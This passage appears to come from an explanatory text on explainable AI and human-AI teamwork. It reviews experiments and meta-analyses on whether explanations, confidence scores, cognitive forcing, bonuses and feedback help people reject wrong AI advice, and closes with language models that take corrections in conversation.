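Calculating a model's sparsity is much easier than running an experiment with 3,800 people. In the apartment experiments, using two features instead of eight did help people predict the model if they could see the weights, but it didn't make the visible weights any more useful for spotting mistakes. A proxy that works for one measure of understanding may therefore fail for another. Explanations can also be equally sparse but differ in how well people understand them, as in Kim's recipe test, where the two kinds of ingredient list were the same length. Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes.

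Researchers also often use an explanation's correctness as a proxy for how well it helps people predict a model. Baer and colleagues' results suggest that a method's correctness could rise from 55% to 70% and still leave most users close to guessing. Even a perfect score wouldn't mean that most people could predict the model. Correctness still matters for other reasons, especially when a program uses people's objections to an explanation to retrain a network.

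Simulated people, like those in *CoAX*, are a more elaborate proxy. In one simulation, they predicted the AI better from attribution charts as the number of features rose to nine. In the apartment experiment, however, real people who saw eight weights did worse than those who saw two. The tasks differ because people can add the bars on a chart directly, but have to multiply each weight by its feature's value before adding. A simulation that fits people doing one task may therefore be wrong about the other. Bin Rawshan and colleagues recommend using their simulation only to form hypotheses to test on real people.

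## Do explanations improve people's decisions?

In the apartment experiments, people who could see the two-feature model's weights predicted its output best, but they were no better than other participants at using its predictions. To improve decisions, an explanation has to help people tell right advice from wrong.

### What an explanation would have to do

Suppose an AI reads X-rays with 85% accuracy, and a doctor working alone is right 75% of the time. The doctor sees the AI's answer for each X-ray and makes the final decision. In 100 X-rays, the AI gives 85 right answers. If the doctor changes 10% of these to wrong answers, 76.5 remain right. If she also corrects 40% of the AI's 15 wrong answers, that adds 6. Together they are right 82.5% of the time.

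That is augmentation without synergy. The team beats the doctor's usual 75% but not the AI's 85%, because she spoiled 8.5 right answers to rescue 6 wrong ones. If a is the AI's accuracy, s the share of right answers she spoils and r the share of wrong answers she rescues, then

team accuracy = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r

and the team beats the AI only if (1 − a)r is greater than as. With an 85% accurate AI, the doctor's rescue rate has to be more than 5.7 times her spoiling rate. With a 95% accurate AI, it has to be more than 19 times as high, since there are fewer mistakes to rescue and more right answers to spoil.

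An explanation could change the doctor's behaviour in several ways:

| Effect of the explanation | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers rescued | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 40% | 82.5% |
| She accepts more advice of both kinds | 5% | 20% | 83.8% |
| She accepts all advice | 0% | 0% | 85% |
| She questions more advice of both kinds | 15% | 60% | 81.3% |
| She gets better at telling right advice from wrong | 5% | 50% | 88.3% |

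In the second row, accuracy rises even though the doctor catches half as many of the AI's mistakes. A merely persuasive explanation can therefore raise the team's accuracy to the AI's 85%, but not beyond it. Researchers who only compare people working with and without AI could mistake this persuasion for better judgement.

The possible gain also depends on whether the doctor and the AI make the same mistakes. If their errors are unrelated, she would get about 11 of the AI's 15 mistakes right on her own, and a team that settled every disagreement correctly would reach 96% accuracy. If she gets all 15 wrong too, she can't correct any of them unless the explanation teaches her something new about the X-ray. She needs to know when the AI is likely to be wrong, which Bansal, Nushi and colleagues call its "error boundary" in *Beyond Accuracy*.

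### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Many experiments have seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked at eight of them, including the apartment study, and found that the AI would have done better without the people in every case. Here are four of the eight:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
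|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting people's income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Pricing apartments (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

Bansal and colleagues therefore ran a new experiment with 1,626 people recruited online, in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI was right on 84% of the beer reviews, 84% of the book reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot studies, people without help had scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions. Participants judging reviews earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they couldn't reach by copying the AI's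 answers.

About 100 people took part in each condition:

- no AI;
- the AI's answer and its confidence in that answer;
- the answer, the confidence and an explanation of the answer;
- the answer, the confidence and explanations of the two likeliest answers;
- an adaptive version, which explained the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low.

For reviews, the explanations highlighted words that LIME identified as important. In another condition, the adaptive version used phrases that one of the researchers picked by hand. For the LSAT, which depends on reasoning, all the explanations were short written arguments that the researchers adapted from a test-preparation book or wrote themselves.

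Every group with AI achieved synergy, but no explanation did significantly better than the confidence score alone. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Given how much individual scores varied, the true benefit of that explanation was probably no more than about half a percentage point.

The average combines two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted more of its advice in both cases, like the doctor in the second row of the table. The AI was no more accurate than they were, so accepting more of its advice brought little overall gain.

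Book reviews were an exception, where explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy on the reviews it got wrong by 5% compared with showing only its confidence. Most people judged these reviews correctly without help, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes were easy to spot and that seeing them may have taught participants to rely on it less. The experiment wasn't designed to test this.

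The confidence score was hard to improve on because it already helped people see where most of the AI's mistakes were likely to be. When Bansal and colleagues split each set of 50 reviews at the AI's median confidence, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were in the less confident half. Adaptive explanations made people agree with the AI less often in that half. But the AI was right about 18 of those 25 reviews, so sceptical people still had to work out which seven answers to reject. In the more confident half, they had to find one mistake among 25 reviews.

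The hand-picked phrases led to no significant improvement over LIME's, so poor explanations weren't the whole problem either. On beer reviews, 70% of the people who saw the hand-picked phrases called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence, although the first group wasn't significantly more accurate.

This is strong evidence that highlighted words and short arguments don't help laypeople much on tasks like these, once they know how confident the AI is. It is weaker evidence about experts and about explanations of a whole model. A doctor who reads that a model treats asthma as lowering a patient's risk learns something she couldn't learn from a confidence score, because the model may be very confident about asthmatic patients. The participants also learned after every answer whether they were right, which helped them judge the AI in all the conditions,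 whereas doctors often find out weeks later or never.

### What 106 experiments showed

In a meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 comparisons. They included only experiments that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments scored performance in different units, they converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a slight correction for small samples.

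People with AI did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with AI outscores a randomly chosen person without it about 67% of the time. But people with AI did worse than whichever was better, the person alone or the AI alone, with a g of −0.23. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers publish gains over people alone more readily than failures, so the 0.64 may be somewhat too high. They found no such signs for the −0.23.

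Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to both, but that may go too far. Their analysis compared results from experiments that differed in many other ways, and a difference can exist without being statistically significant. It also pooled all kinds of explanation, so the effects of good and misleading ones could have cancelled out. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of an explanation depends on the type of AI, but they had too few studies to check. Bansal and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about what explanations do, because it randomly assigned people to conditions within the same task.

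Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 user studies and found contradictory results on which explanations people need and whether they help. They blame vague task descriptions and too little testing with the intended users. They also report that people who know the subject well rely less on explanations of single recommendations and care more about how the model works overall. An average taken mostly over laypeople reading explanations of single answers could fail to reflect this difference.

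The result did depend on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). This is partly because a weaker AI makes more mistakes that people can correct and gives fewer right answers that they can wrongly override.

The results also depended on the kind of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the pair did better (g = 0.19), though that gain could be due to chance. In over 95% of the set-ups, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance, so researchers had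 hardly tested this main alternative to explaining an AI's advice.

### The automated update of October 2026

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) built a system to keep their meta-analysis current as new experiments appear. AI agents search for papers, decide which ones qualify, extract the numbers and update the averages. The system covers only generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, not simple predictive models like the hospital's readmission formula.

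The run of 26 October 2026 included 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, with a g of 0.53. Only 171 of the comparisons came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, with a g of −0.35. Removing eight unusual experiments reduced this loss to −0.20. The pattern matches that of 2024, even though the studies are almost entirely different and most of the earlier ones tested older kinds of AI.

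This time, people's gains over working alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues tested many characteristics of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, but a p-value this low would remain significant after a strict correction for 20 tests. The bigger problem is that the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. For example, they may have used stronger AI or fewer crowdworkers, and both were associated with larger gains. Vaccaro and colleagues examined each characteristic separately, so they couldn't isolate its effect, and they call these analyses exploratory.

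Even if explanations caused the gain, they may have done so by persuading people to accept more of the AI's advice, which tends to produce augmentation when the AI is better than the person. In AutoAnalysis, the AI outperformed people by a significant margin on decision tasks, so persuasion alone could account for larger gains there. An explanation that helped people reject wrong advice should also bring them closer to synergy, but Vaccaro and colleagues report that explanations were linked only to augmentation. Dividing the work between the person and the AI was associated with better results on both measures (p = 0.005 for augmentation and p = 0.031 for synergy).

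The result also depends on whether the agents correctly recorded which set-ups included an explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they describe as a sanity check. They also had an AI model from another company check 30 papers per stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the extracted data. But finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in up to about 10% of all the papers, and two AI models can make the same mistake. Vaccaro and colleagues say larger independent checks are needed, including of how the agents classified the experiments.

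### When does a team beat both its members?

A meta-analysis can show that teams do worse than a strong AI, but we can't tell from final scores whether people followed too much wrong advice or rejected too much right advice. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives the conditions for synergy from what people do when they disagree with the AI. This approach requires people to give a first answer before seeing the advice, as do the four outcomes that Schemmer and colleagues defined.

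Suppose that whenever the person and the AI agree, their shared answer stands. The team's result can then differ from the AI's only when the person sticks to her own answer, and from her own result only when she switches to the AI's. If each outcome is measured as a share of all cases,

team accuracy − AI accuracy = correct self-reliance − incorrect self-reliance

team accuracy − person's accuracy = correct AI reliance − over-reliance

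Synergy requires both differences to be positive. The person has to keep right answers against wrong advice more often than she keeps wrong answers against right advice, and the AI has to correct her more often than it misleads her. For the doctor reading X-rays, the first difference is 6 − 8.5 = −2.5 points and the second is 7.5, so she gets augmentation but not synergy. If people sometimes abandon an answer they share with the AI, both differences change by the share of cases where this turns a wrong answer right, minus the share where it turns a right answer wrong.

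These conditions follow from counting, so they can't explain how to achieve synergy. They do show what an experiment needs to measure. Campagner and colleagues applied them to seven sets of medical decisions, five of which used a simulated AI:

| Task | Doctors' first answers right | AI right | Final answers right | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Kept a wrong answer against right advice |
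|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart recordings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy: inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy: colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

The last three tasks show synergy, and they are the three in which the unaided doctors were better than the AI. This agrees with the 2024 meta-analysis, although seven datasets are too few to establish a rule. The large gain on spinal X-rays came from only seven orthopaedists and 12 images, so a few unusual cases could account for much of it.

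Counts from Campagner and colleagues suggest that doctors in the first four tasks fell short of the AI mainly because they followed it too little. This may be because they had already committed themselves to an answer. In all four tasks, doctors who started with a wrong answer rejected right advice more often than they accepted it. In the knee study, radiologists took the AI's advice in only 46 of the 284 cases where they were wrong at first and it was right. Campagner and colleagues describe the four tasks as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages doctors from correcting it, but in the 223 knee cases where the radiologists were right at first and the AI was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer only 21 times.

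A persuasive explanation would probably have helped these radiologists, but it would have harmed people who already accepted too much advice. Campagner and colleagues didn't compare advice with and without explanations, so their data can't confirm this. Still, this difference between people is one reason explanations can help in one experiment and do nothing in another. A hospital should therefore find out whether its doctors accept too much advice or too little before it decides what to show them.

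### When accuracy isn't the goal

Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. If the six wrong answers that the doctor corrected were missed cancers, and the 8.5 right answers she changed led only to unnecessary second scans, the hospital might well prefer the team to the more accurate AI. Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, argue for also judging joint decisions on criteria such as fairness and accountability.

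*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix et al., 2026) tested whether explanations can make decisions fairer. Forty-eight Americans without special expertise decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles were based on COMPAS records from Florida. Half of the candidates had gone on to reoffend. Daish and colleagues copied each criminal history across Black and white men and women to remove its existing link to race and sex.

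Participants made decisions in three conditions, whose order varied between people: alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI was, which ethnic group it disadvantaged and which features contributed to the bias. Both the recommendations and the charts were simulated. The recommendations were right exactly half the time, so following them couldn't improve anyone's accuracy, which stayed at about 60% in all three conditions.

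To measure fairness, Daish and colleagues calculated how accurate each person was for Black and for white candidates, and took the size of the gap between the two figures. They did the same for men and women. The gaps were significantly smaller with the fairness charts than when people worked alone. But people made eight decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and this could explain the result. Someone without any bias will still do slightly better on one group by luck, and luck matters more when there are fewer decisions. The last column below gives the average gap for an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time:

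| Condition | Decisions | Gap by race | Gap by sex | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27 points | 24 points | 27 points |
| With recommendations | 16 | 17 points | 17 points | 19 points |
| With recommendations and fairness charts | 32 | 11 points | 11 points | 14 points |

The gaps shrink about as much as they would if the charts had no effect. This calculation suggests that the unequal numbers were a significant problem, although Daish and colleagues say that a simulation they ran beforehand found none.

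They also report that people became better at denying parole to the right candidates. The share of denials that were correct rose from 45% when people worked alone to 63% with the charts. The 45% figure is hard to reconcile with the other results, because when half of the candidates reoffend, anyone who is right more than half the time must also be right in more than half of their denials. The figure is possibly this low because the calculation gave a zero wherever someone had denied nobody, which would happen most often with only eight decisions.

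The charts had a clearer drawback in usability. On a standard usability questionnaire, people rated the system 76 out of 100 when they worked alone, 73 with recommendations and 65 with the charts. They also agreed with the AI about as often with the charts as without them. A better test of fairness explanations would give people the same number of decisions in every condition and use an AI with real biases for the charts to reveal.

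## Why do people follow wrong advice that comes with an explanation, and what helps?

Wrong advice can leave people worse off than no advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised, suggested replacements, and explained each suggestion by how many carbohydrates it would save and how similar it would taste. In a quarter of the meals, the AI overlooked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing another one. On those meals, people working alone picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the AI's advice and explanation straight away.

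Following wrong advice is sometimes reasonable. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a person who is right 60% of the time and is advised by an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure, it is sensible to accept the AI's answer, even though doing so counts as overreliance under the usual definition when the answer turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld would instead judge her choice by which of the two was more likely to be right, given what she knew at the time.

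By that standard, the people judging meals had good reason to trust the AI in general. It identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, compared with 42% for people working alone. But they could have done even better by comparing the AI's list of ingredients, which was on the screen, with the photograph. They could then have noticed, for example, that the bread was missing.

### Does an explanation act as a sign of competence?

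Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people rarely think through each explanation and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is, which improves merely because an explanation is present. If so, explanations should make people accept more advice, both right and wrong, and the content of an explanation should hardly matter.

The prediction that explanations make people accept more advice, right or wrong, has held up fairly well. Bansal and colleagues found this with beer reviews and law-school questions. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found it again when 95 people judged whether tutors had praised students effectively, meaning for effort instead of ability. GPT-4, a language model, gave the advice, which was right in 16 of every 20 cases. When the advice came with written reasons, people followed about 78% of the wrong advice, up from about 72% without reasons,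 and rejected about 13% of the right advice, down from about 16%.

But the content of an explanation does seem to matter. Highlighting parts of the tutor's message is also a form of explanation, yet it had no significant effect on either figure in the same experiment. People spent about 10 to 12 seconds on each case when they saw written reasons, compared with 6 or 7 when they saw only the answer, so they probably read the reasons. It seems more likely that they found the reasons convincing than that they trusted anything resembling an explanation. However, Fok and Weld cite research in which explanations increased trust regardless of their quality.

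### When checking takes as much effort as the task

People may also decide, not necessarily consciously, whether checking is worth the trouble. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this choice as a formula. A person who weighs results against effort will accept the AI's advice if

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

Here P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right, γ is the reward for a right answer, β is the penalty for a wrong one, and λ is the penalty for the effort of working out the answer. Suppose a doctor would be right 85% of the time on her own, with γ = 1, β = 1 and λ = 0.2. She will accept any advice that has at least a 75% chance of being right. She gives up some accuracy to save effort, even though she knows exactly how reliable she and the AI are.

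Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, add that people can also check the AI's explanation, which may take less effort than solving the problem alone. They ran five experiments in which a total of 731 people had to choose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people were in pilot studies. Some participants also saw a line tracing the AI's path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the line crossed a wall.

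People followed wrong advice about as often with the line as without it on mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares. The line reduced overreliance on mazes of 50 by 50, where finding the exit without help was hard. It also raised accuracy, so people weren't simply rejecting more advice overall.

To reduce overreliance, the explanation also had to be easy to follow. People who got the path in words, such as "left, left, up, right", followed more wrong advice than people who saw the line, and about as much as people who had no explanation. This counts against the idea that people take any explanation as a sign of competence, because the written directions should then have increased overreliance. However, this comparison was exploratory, and the researchers had designed the task to keep trust steady, for instance by letting everyone see the AI make mistakes during practice.

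In the most extreme version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it followed wrong advice. People evidently reject advice they know is wrong. But a program that could detect that the line crossed a wall could reject the path on its own.

The effort of checking an explanation doesn't easily explain why people followed wrong advice about the meals, since they could have compared the short list with the photograph in a few seconds. Effort is a better explanation when the material to check is long or technical, or when a doctor has many more patients to see.

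### When the explanation can't settle the question

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps people verify the answer. A path through a maze does this, because anyone can trace it and see whether it reaches the exit. They compare the maze to mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check.

Highlighted words in a film review may not be enough to check an AI's answer. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a reviewer praises the special effects and the theme, then concludes that the film was terrible. The AI highlights the praise and calls the review positive. The highlighted phrases are positive, so a reader can find the mistake only by reading the rest of the review. An AI can also give the right answer for a bad reason. A person may then reject the answer, and even someone who doesn't has to solve the problem from scratch. No explanation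 can fully verify a prediction about the future. The nurse could check every term in the readmission formula and still not know whether the 70-year-old will be readmitted.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanations let people verify the answer. The explanations did so in five tasks, including the mazes and trivia questions, and all five showed synergy. Three of the other 24 tasks also showed synergy, but people achieved it with just the AI's answer and confidence. However, Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the explanations, and they accept that verifiability is a matter of degree, which leaves room for judgement about where to draw the line.

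This account and the effort account differ on what happens when people try harder. Bansal and colleagues' participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, but highlighted words still helped them no more than a confidence score. This result favours Fok and Weld's account. Vasconcelos and colleagues reply that judging a review may be too easy for an explanation to save any effort. Their results also suggest that being able to verify an answer isn't enough, since people could trace the line through a small maze and it made no difference.

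### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model with a systematic bias. The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. The explanations were images that indicated what the model had responded to.

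Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. HealthDay (2023) reports that they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause, and that two descriptions came without AI to measure their unaided accuracy. Their accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with an ordinary model and its explanations but fell by 11.3 points with the biased models, and explanations didn't prevent the harm. On those figures, a hospital's average accuracy would still rise if the model were biased for one patient in five, which could hide the problem.

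The experiment doesn't show which of the three accounts is right, because all three could apply to an image that marks part of a scan. Such an image looks like evidence, takes effort to interpret, and may show which part of the scan influenced the model without showing whether the patient has pneumonia. The clinicians also had less reason to check because they were answering a survey instead of treating patients. Still, the result extends the evidence on overreliance from online volunteers to professionals judging cases in their own field. Jabbour at least partly blamed the tools and told Michigan Medicine that clinicians need better ways to understand why a model makes a specific decision.

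Better visual explanations may not be enough to improve people's decisions. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a heat map. The further gain from the heat map was not significant.

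### Does expertise protect people?

The experiment on praise compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Chen and colleagues report that the tutors followed wrong advice 66% of the time and the others 74%. Those averages include a condition without any AI, in which nobody had advice to follow. Leaving it out gives the following averages:

| | Tutors | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 70% | 71% |
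| Followed wrong advice | 70% | 80% |
| Rejected right advice | 18% | 11% |
| Right with AI | 72% | 76% |

The tutors rejected more of the AI's advice than the other group did, both when it was wrong and when it was right. Out of every 20 cases, their scepticism led, on average, to less than half an extra correct answer in the four with wrong advice and more than one extra mistake in the 16 with right advice. Both groups were less accurate than the AI, which was right 80% of the time.

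Chen and colleagues treat this as a difference between experts and novices, but the tutors were no better than the others at judging praise without AI. Everyone had studied guidelines and examples beforehand, which may have removed any advantage the tutors had. The tutors were also much younger, averaging 22 years old compared with 39. The experiment suggests that professional training can make people more sceptical of AI, but it doesn't test what happens when they are more skilled at the task.

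There is only weak evidence so far that skill helps, though it ought to, because recognising a right answer takes some knowledge of the task. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers were more accurate than students whether the AI was right or wrong, but the differences weren't significant. Some of the radiographers had only recently qualified, and everyone read the images on their own devices instead of clinical screens.

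### Answering first, or waiting for the advice

If people ignore explanations out of habit, a program can interrupt the habit. Medicine uses checklists and diagnostic pauses for this purpose, and psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. Buçinca and colleagues tried three versions in the meal task. People either chose an ingredient before seeing the advice and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click a button to see it.

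People in these groups followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the advice immediately. They picked the right ingredient on those meals 27% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the advice immediately and 49% for people without AI. The three versions didn't differ significantly from one another.

Accuracy over all the meals hardly changed, at 57% with forcing and 56% without it. Since three quarters of the advice was right, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the meals with right advice from about 72% to 67%, because people rejected some of that advice. Forcing had a much larger effect on the meals with wrong advice, but right advice was three times as common, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Vasconcelos and colleagues also conclude that forcing reduced reliance on right advice. Answering first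 can therefore backfire with people who already accept too little advice, as it may have done with the radiologists in Campagner and colleagues' knee study.

Forcing also lowers satisfaction, though by less than Buçinca and colleagues suggest in their summary. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, against 2.64), but they didn't like or trust them significantly less. The stronger evidence is that, across all the designs with AI, people who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong.

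Forcing may also help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues divided people by their need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy mental effort. The full task was to find the right ingredient and choose the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised success on the full task from 2% to 11% among people with a high need for cognition. Among the rest, success rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups gained a similar amount on finding the right ingredient, so people who enjoy thinking may have had an advantage mainly in the second, harder step.

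### Paying people to think for themselves

Participants in the meal experiment earned $2.50, and only the top scorer in each batch got a bonus. Many experiments give participants even less reason to check the advice. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on decisions with AI, and at least 36 of the 88 that described participants' pay mentioned no bonus. Some of the overreliance in this literature may therefore come from people who had little to gain from being right.

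Larger rewards help. When Vasconcelos and colleagues raised the payment for solving a maze correctly from one cent to 50 cents, people followed wrong advice less often. An employer could also pay a bonus for each correct answer that someone reaches independently. In the formula that Holstein and colleagues use, a bonus of λ / P_H exactly offsets the effort. For the doctor who is right 85% of the time, the bonus is 0.2 / 0.85, or about 0.24. With this bonus, she should accept advice only if it is at least as likely to be right as she is.

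Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. Everyone saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the photograph themselves. One group earned six pence for every right answer. Another earned three pence, plus a three-pence bonus if they had classified the photograph themselves. A third group earned three pence plus a six-pence bonus, which was available only when the AI's confidence was low.

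| | No bonus | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus when AI is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice where AI was stronger | 73% | 30% | 52% |
| Accepted advice where people were stronger | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Right where AI was stronger | 81% | 84% | 87% |
| Right where people were stronger | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| Right overall | 64% | 63% | 65% |

Both bonuses made people accept less advice, even on photographs where the AI was stronger, but their accuracy on those photographs didn't fall. They had already seen the AI's answer, so they could choose to solve the problem, enter the same answer and collect the bonus. People who could earn a bonus on every photograph gave the AI's answer this way 45% of the time, compared with 17% without a bonus. Some had probably reached the same answer on their own, but others admitted that they did it for the money. The drop in acceptance therefore overstates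 how much more independently people were thinking.

The most promising result is the rise from 50% to 57% where people were stronger, but it is less certain than Holstein and colleagues' p-value of less than 0.001 implies. They report an effect size of 0.25. With two groups of 60, an ordinary comparison would give a t value of about 1.4, and a difference that size could easily arise by chance. Their method of weighting participants seems to have treated the groups as far larger than they were. People offered the targeted bonus also found the work more demanding and finished fewer photographs, an average of 23.6 compared with 25.4 without a bonus.

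### Learning where the AI goes wrong

Forcing and payment give people reasons to think, but they don't teach them which advice to doubt. People could learn this by finding out, case after case, whether they and the AI were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had given people this feedback.

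When people saw explanations but got no feedback, they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (average g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they did better than that benchmark (g = 0.30), though this average comes from only 24 comparisons and is compatible with no synergy. Feedback made no clear difference when there were no explanations. Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback lets people learn when an explanation is a reliable sign that the advice is right.

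The studies being compared also differed in other ways, and none randomly assigned people to work with or without feedback. The results stayed in the same direction when Berger and colleagues controlled for each of the other characteristics in the meta-analysis, one at a time. But explanations may not be essential, since participants in Bansal and colleagues' study also got feedback and achieved synergy without explanations.

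Berger and colleagues didn't measure how often people accepted right and wrong advice, but people can't achieve synergy just by becoming more sceptical or more trusting. If further experiments confirm its effect, feedback would have an advantage over forcing and payment, which both reduced people's use of right advice.

Hospitals can't always provide good feedback. The nurse has to wait thirty days to learn whether a patient came back. If she called a high-risk patient and he stayed well, she still won't know whether the model was wrong or her call helped. She could practise on old records, with the outcome revealed after each case, but she could learn the wrong lesson from them. A doctor who practised on the pneumonia data would see patient after patient with asthma survive, and would learn to trust the model's dangerous predictions about these patients.

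## What changes when the model can explain itself in conversation?

People mostly had to correct the models described so far through special controls, such as a curve to redraw or a word to mark as important. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce text. People can correct it in ordinary words, and it can answer questions about its output the same way.

Suppose the hospital gives the nurse a language model that reads patients' records and suggests which ones to call. It puts a man near the top of the list because his record lists him as living alone. She types that he has moved to a nursing home, and the model moves him down. She then asks why another patient ranks so high. When she doesn't understand a term in the reply, the model gives her a simpler version, whereas an attribution chart would have looked the same to her as to a statistician.

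### How long does a correction last?

A language model computes each reply from its parameters and its context, which is all the text it receives as input, including the conversation so far. Typing a correction adds to the context but leaves the parameters unchanged. To make the correction last longer, someone has to put it elsewhere:

| Where the correction goes | Whose replies it affects | How long it lasts |
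|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | The nurse's, in that conversation | Until the conversation ends, or the software drops its early part to make room |
| Stored instructions, which the software adds to the context of each new conversation | Everyone's whose conversations include them | Until someone edits or deletes them |
| The parameters, through further training | Everyone's who uses that version of the model | Until more training alters it or a new model replaces this one |

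A correction made only in conversation, like an intervention on a concept, can fix the nurse's current case, but the model may make the same mistake with later patients. If she wants the model never to count nursing-home residents as living alone, someone has to store that rule or train the model on it. Training takes more work and can change how the model handles other cases.

Ordinary words are easy to use but imprecise. When the nurse cuts the 0.8 in the readmission formula to 0.5, she can calculate the effect on any patient. If she tells a language model to give less weight to living alone, she can't know how much less, or whether it will also start to ignore patients who have no family nearby. The model may reply that it has understood, but she still has to check what it does with other patients.

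### Agentic interpretability

A language model could also help people work out what to correct. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, imagine one that tells a programmer it understands her code poorly and suggests adding documentation to its stored instructions. They use the term "agentic interpretability" for methods with three features:

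- The model offers help without waiting for the right question.
- The person's understanding develops over many turns of conversation.
- The model builds up a picture of what the person knows, and the person builds up a picture of how the model works.

The model's information about the user can be as simple as an earlier message saying that she has never heard of gravitational waves. It can also be an organised record of what she has understood and what still confuses her. Without either, the model has to guess what she needs or explain everything at length.

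A chatbot can answer a nurse's questions over many turns without raising anything itself. If she overruled three suggestions about heart patients, an agentic chatbot might point out that all three patients had just changed medication and ask whether she had taken that into account. She would then learn something about the model that she hadn't thought to ask about.

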